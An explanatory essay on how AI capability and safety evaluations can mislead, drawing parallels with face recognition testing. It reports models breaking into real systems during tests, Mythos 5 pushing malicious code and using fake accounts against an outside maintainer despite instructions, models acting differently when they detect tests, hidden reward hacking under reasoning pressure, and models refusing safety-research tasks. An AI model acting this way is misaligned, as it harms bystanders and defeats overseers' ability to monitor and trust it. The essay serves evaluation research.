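Gender Shades tested software that guesses gender, but people cited it as a test of face recognition. Language model benchmarks can cause similar confusion because they are often named after broad abilities, such as "reasoning". For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined abilities, chose tasks and calculated scores. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

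One way to check construct validity is to see whether different tests of the same ability agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, which has many benchmarks. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and scores on them should agree less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

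Even a correct answer may not show the ability a question was meant to test. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models solved two problems written by the mathematician Jay Pantone with valid methods that relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so these solutions received full credit. That is fair if the benchmark is about getting answers, but less so if a reader takes the score as a measure of how well models prove theorems.

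### What happens when people use the models?

Operational tests were the rarest kind of evidence in face recognition. The closest equivalent for AI models is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who may use AI and compare the two groups' results.

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports such a trial with 16 programmers, who did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. Models of the period already did impressively on coding benchmarks, but benchmark tasks are self-contained and come with automatic tests. The programmers had to meet their projects' unwritten standards, and they already knew the code, so they had less to gain from help.

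METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR called this only "very weak evidence" because some programmers were avoiding tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial may have missed the work where AI helps most. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the original group's result as essentially unchanged, but it appears to mistake the 18% saving for another slowdown.

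The same review cites records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the rate of incidents had all grown several times faster than those gains. A benchmark that stops when the code passes its tests wouldn't measure these increases.

Biology offers a similar contrast between benchmark scores and practical help. Frontier models outperform experts on question sets about laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory, randomly assigning 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared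 with 6.6% of the internet group.

Those percentages correspond to about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Their result is good evidence against assuming that a model with an expert-level test score can turn a beginner into an expert, but weak evidence that the models gave no help.

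Trials also go out of date. METR says it can usually measure a model's time horizon in a few weeks, but a trial with people can take months, and companies may release better models before it ends. We can't tell from the 2025 slowdown or the laboratory result how much the models of late 2026 would help, just as police can't judge new face recognition software by an old audit.

### Why distrust can also mislead

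A reader who had dismissed every benchmark as leaked or selectively reported would have missed one of the fastest improvements in the history of AI. These are scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The first figure, from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, was the best score at the time and equals 3 of 48 problems. The last equals 40 of 41.

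The test changed between the third row and the last. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026. But these changes can't explain much of the rise. Even if all 19 problems had been impossible to answer correctly before, o4-mini's three correct answers would have been about 10% of the remaining 29.

OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain the improvement either, because Epoch describes that access as exclusive and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8%. As with NIST's results between 2013 and 2018, several competing developers improved on a largely secret test, which is hard to explain unless the technology got better.

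The best confirmation of a benchmark score comes from outside the benchmark. When a model solves an open problem, it cannot have got the answer from a leak. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. GPT-6 Astra later helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The bound had been 246 for more than a decade before the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. Astra also improved a term in a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for over 80 years.

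Even so, a nearly perfect score doesn't mean a model can solve every mathematical problem. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. They gave each model one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Epoch AI reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by late October. The 3% therefore describes what one model did with one attempt per problem and a fixed budget, not the limit of what AI can do.

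### When a score is too low

In most of the face recognition cases, the headline figure made the technology look better than it was in use. Capability scores can easily understate what a model can do. A face recognition algorithm produces its similarity scores without help, but a language model's performance depends on the instructions, memory and tools that the tester gives it. If the model fails, the cause may be a poor setup.

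OpenAI described such a case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly at the benchmark's puzzle games. The company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

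OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but it uses both settings in its own products, and ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra confirmed that they can make a large difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard harness as a way to compare all models under the same conditions. Both positions are reasonable, since a common setup is fairer for ranking models and the developer's own setup is a better guide to what its customers will get. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups.

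Faulty questions also lower scores, as faulty photographs did in NIST's 2018 test. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems across all tiers, which raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified could be too low or too high. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that an earlier model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required a function name that the task never mentioned. The flawed problems made up at least 16% of the benchmark. If they had all been impossible, no model could have scored above about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which helped reveal that it had learned some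 of the answers in training.

OpenAI told developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The best scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark as well, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass, while others had tests that rejected correct solutions, so nobody can tell from the total whether 80.3% is too high or too low.

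## Which lessons hold for safety tests of frontier AI models?

Unlike capability tests, which measure what a model can do, safety tests check for things it should not do, such as helping someone build a weapon or attacking computers outside its task. Some of these failures would matter even if they happened only once in a million uses, so testers may never see the errors that matter most. Measuring a face recognition system's false match rate at a strict threshold is difficult for the same reason.

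### What no failures in 3,000 trials can show

Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If it fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3,000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but can't rule out a rate just under that. The shortcut is known as the rule of three:

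highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that statisticians have published bounds of this kind since at least 1934. The same rule applies to NPL's finding of no false positives at the strictest setting of the British police software.

A 0.1% failure rate over a billion uses would mean a million failures. To show that a billion uses would probably cause at most one failure, a tester would need about three billion trials with none.

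Multiplying a test's failure rate by the number of uses gives a valid estimate of failures only if the trials resemble real use. Most people never ask a model for anything dangerous. If one use in 10,000 were a dangerous request, a billion uses would include 100,000 such requests, and a failure rate of 0.1% would produce 100 failures instead of a million. But a determined attacker rewords a request until something works, so a test with one attempt per request could greatly understate the risk.

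*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication but warns that this method ignores correlated failures and attackers who adapt. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The paper's narrowest definition covers only harmful answers, a wider one adds all answers to prompts the model should have refused, and the widest also includes gibberish.

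Researchers have looked for more efficient ways to measure rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model to estimate how often the normal version would give a harmful answer. It found that many harmful answers are too rare to show up in ordinary tests but would occur at the scale of public use. The method requires access to the model's internal weights, which outside testers rarely have for a closed model. The researchers also chose prompts that were fairly likely to cause trouble, so the estimated rates don't describe everyday use.

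How many trials are enough depends on how serious a wrong decision would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator would need 915 trials without harm if an unsafe model causes harm in 1% of trials, 9,204 if the rate is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. These figures are based on a "safe" model that causes harm half as often as the unsafe one. If the safe model never caused harm, about half as many trials would be enough.

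Developers often rely on several safeguards at once, but multiplying their failure rates gives the rate at which they all fail together only if the failures are independent. The same cleverly worded request may fool two filters, much as one lookalike can fool both face recognition software and its reviewer. If each filter passes 3,000 trials, each could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, and multiplying those rates would predict that both fail once in a million requests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a 2020 result that doesn't assume independence. It would guarantee only that both fail in fewer than one in 2,000 requests, which is no better than the guarantee from passing 6,000 trials of the whole system.

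The rule of three also assumes that testers notice every failure. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

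Four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one in about 120 million, is a poor estimate of the risk because in most of those transcripts the model had no way to reach the internet. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where models did have internet access and some safety filters were off, they took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, according to its *Incident Report*. The two rates differ largely because they have different denominators, as the false alert rates for live police cameras did.

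### Harmful answers and wrongful refusals

Developers use training and filters to make a model refuse dangerous requests. A filter can work much like a face recognition threshold, by giving each request a danger score and blocking those above a set level. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous. These figures are invented:

| Filter setting | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are wrong | Correct decisions |
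|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 300 (30%) | 100 (0.01%) | 12% | 99.96% |
| Medium | 100 (10%) | 999 (0.1%) | 53% | 99.89% |
| Strict | 20 (2%) | 9,990 (1%) | 91% | 99.0% |

The filter with the highest accuracy can let through the most harm. Reporting only the share of dangerous requests a model refuses has the opposite problem, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. A useful report gives both the share of dangerous requests the model answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses, measured at the setting customers get.

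Developers may reasonably give different users different settings. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives the public a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with tight limits on cybersecurity help, and gives approved security professionals a version that refuses less, with monitoring. A test of one version doesn't show how often the other refuses or how risky it is.

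Refusals can also hide the behaviour a test is meant to detect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, often refused to do the research tasks. A refusal gives little evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged the work. Testers have to decide how to count these runs, just as face recognition testers have to decide how to count photographs in which the software finds no face.

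### Failures that an average hides

Average failure rates can hide a badly served group here too. Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 dangerous requests in English and one in 200 in another language, which accounts for 2% of all dangerous requests. The overall failure rate is about one in 5,000. About half of all failures come from the second language, and a tester who writes nearly all the prompts in English would miss them.

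Failures can also cluster by subject. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a set of medical questions, and recorded which wrong answers could seriously harm a patient. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made such an error, and many chose the same wrong answer. For several questions, the rate of dangerous errors still averaged above 60% across six ways of using the models, including some that let them look up evidence.

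A hospital could therefore choose a model with a low average error rate and still get dangerous advice on the same kind of case every time. A second model used to check the first would often miss these errors, because it would tend to make the same ones.

### A break-in with the safeguards off

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI had planted a route for the models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one, and the designers followed many standard security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run. Thesis9 gives the numbers as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

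A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts 5% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. It is still very strong evidence of a large jump in ability. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network before April.

The test conditions limit what the result says about the product that OpenAI sells:

- AISI switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and says the results don't reflect how it performs with them on. OpenAI said it had tightened its safeguards after giving AISI an earlier version.
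- The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. A model that makes a lot of noise could succeed here and fail against an alert security team.
- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search, but also fewer ways in.

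Most of these conditions made the task easier than a real attack. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than this network required. The test is a good guide to what could happen if somebody got round the safeguards or stole the model. To estimate what an ordinary customer could do, testers would have to leave the safeguards on, let skilled people try to defeat them, and report how often those attempts succeeded.

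Results for GPT-6 Astra from another evaluator, Irregular, look much less dramatic. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware in which the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none at the top "Elite" level. Both sets of results can be right, as with the two street tests of Corsight's software. Irregular also found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 14%, 15% and 17% at the three lower levels.

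### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Unlike face recognition software, which cannot detect whether a photograph comes from NIST or from a police officer, a language model can often detect that it is being tested, and it may behave differently as a result.

AISI studied this problem after the test in which models acted against real people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten cases, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no connection with the test. AISI says the attempt caused no harm. In its reasoning, the model had described its targets as part of the simulation.

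*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports on replays of the incident, run so that no action could reach the real internet. The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
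|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Recognising a test can distort these rates in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack them more readily than real ones. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in real use. But a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked far less.

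XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say their evidence can't separate the two explanations. Training may well have helped, but a lower attack rate is weak evidence of that when the model recognises the test.

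The two zeros in the table may also mean different things. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if doing so had been easier. A more capable successor could then score worse even if it were no worse behaved.

Testers need to watch a model work as well as ask it what it would do. In one experiment, researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the notes Mythos 5 was working from, such as statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more of this information the model had, the more often it said, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person. It still continued the attack in every run they observed. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

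Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation. The original incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 said much the same about real people. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI has warned that its sabotage tests might not catch a sophisticated model that misbehaves only when it is confident of success.

### When training improves the measure and not the behaviour

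Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as "reward hacking", in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high grade in training without doing the task properly. If training punishes a model for mentioning shortcuts, the model may learn to stop mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which this seems to have happened. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

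By a rough calculation from these figures, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 hacks at the start and left 11 unmentioned. If hacks increased by 26%, there were 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80 and left 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. A count of hacking-related words would have shown a 61% improvement even though the model was cheating more.

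In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This supports the view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Google's example comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

Testers can use new photographs to catch face recognition software that a company has tuned to one test. But if the main evidence of what an AI model is doing is its own reasoning, a new test that relies on the same kind of reasoning may be as misleading as the first. Testers need some independent evidence, such as the features of the finished work that Google examined.

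### Who decides what counts as a failure?

Face recognition tests check whether two photographs show the same person, which is a matter of fact even if clerical errors sometimes give the tester the wrong answer. Many safety tests have no such fact to check against. Experts can disagree about whether a detailed answer about a virus is dangerous or simply educational, and whether a refusal was prudent or useless.

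GPT-6 Astra's score, for example, depends partly on a judgement about what counts as a failure. Järviniemi and colleagues count the model's attacks as failures because the targets were outside the task and the model's instructions, even though the model usually stated, correctly, that its surroundings were fabricated. That seems the safer choice, but one could argue that attacking a fake person harms nobody.

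Testers often use another language model to make thousands of these judgements, as the study of rare harmful answers did. Its errors then affect the measured failure rate, so to interpret that rate, readers need to know how often the judging model agrees with people and how often people agree with one another.

### Testers' access and independence

No AI evaluator combines NIST's independence with its power to run every developer's product on the same secret test and publish the results.

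AISI comes closest to NIST in some respects. It is a government body founded in 2023 that has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its access can be deeper than NIST's. NIST sees only a face recognition algorithm's output, while AISI has read models' full reasoning and run them without their cybersecurity filters. It has also published results that reflected badly on a leading developer and on AISI itself.

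Testers need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model with its safeguards off. For the replay study, AISI and Anthropic worked closely together and agreed that only a few researchers at each could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group could read redacted versions. AISI also arranged to give METR access for an independent review, which offers some protection against AISI and Anthropic missing the same problem.

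Safety tests of AI models support weaker comparisons between companies than NIST's face recognition tests do. By early December, AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, though it planned to test other developers' models. Until it does, buyers and governments can't use the result to judge which developer's model is the most dangerous.

There are good reasons to limit access and disclosure. Malicious users could do serious damage with a model that has no safeguards, and transcripts of an attack may reveal private information or working methods that criminals could copy. Companies may also want to protect trade secrets, and a published test can end up in the training data of the next model. Testers can also be a security risk. AISI paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests after its July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*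 (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it introduced before resuming most work around the start of October.

These reasons justify keeping attack methods and test questions secret, but they are a much weaker case for withholding the number of trials and failures, the safeguards that were on, or the version tested. NIST, for example, publishes all its error rates while keeping its photographs secret.

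Participation is also starting to become a legal duty. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). NIST's tests are voluntary. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors run their own tests or mainly check a company's paperwork, and on how much they can publish. A yearly audit may also come too late for many models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026, and over those months the success rate on AISI's hardest network rose from zero to 100%.
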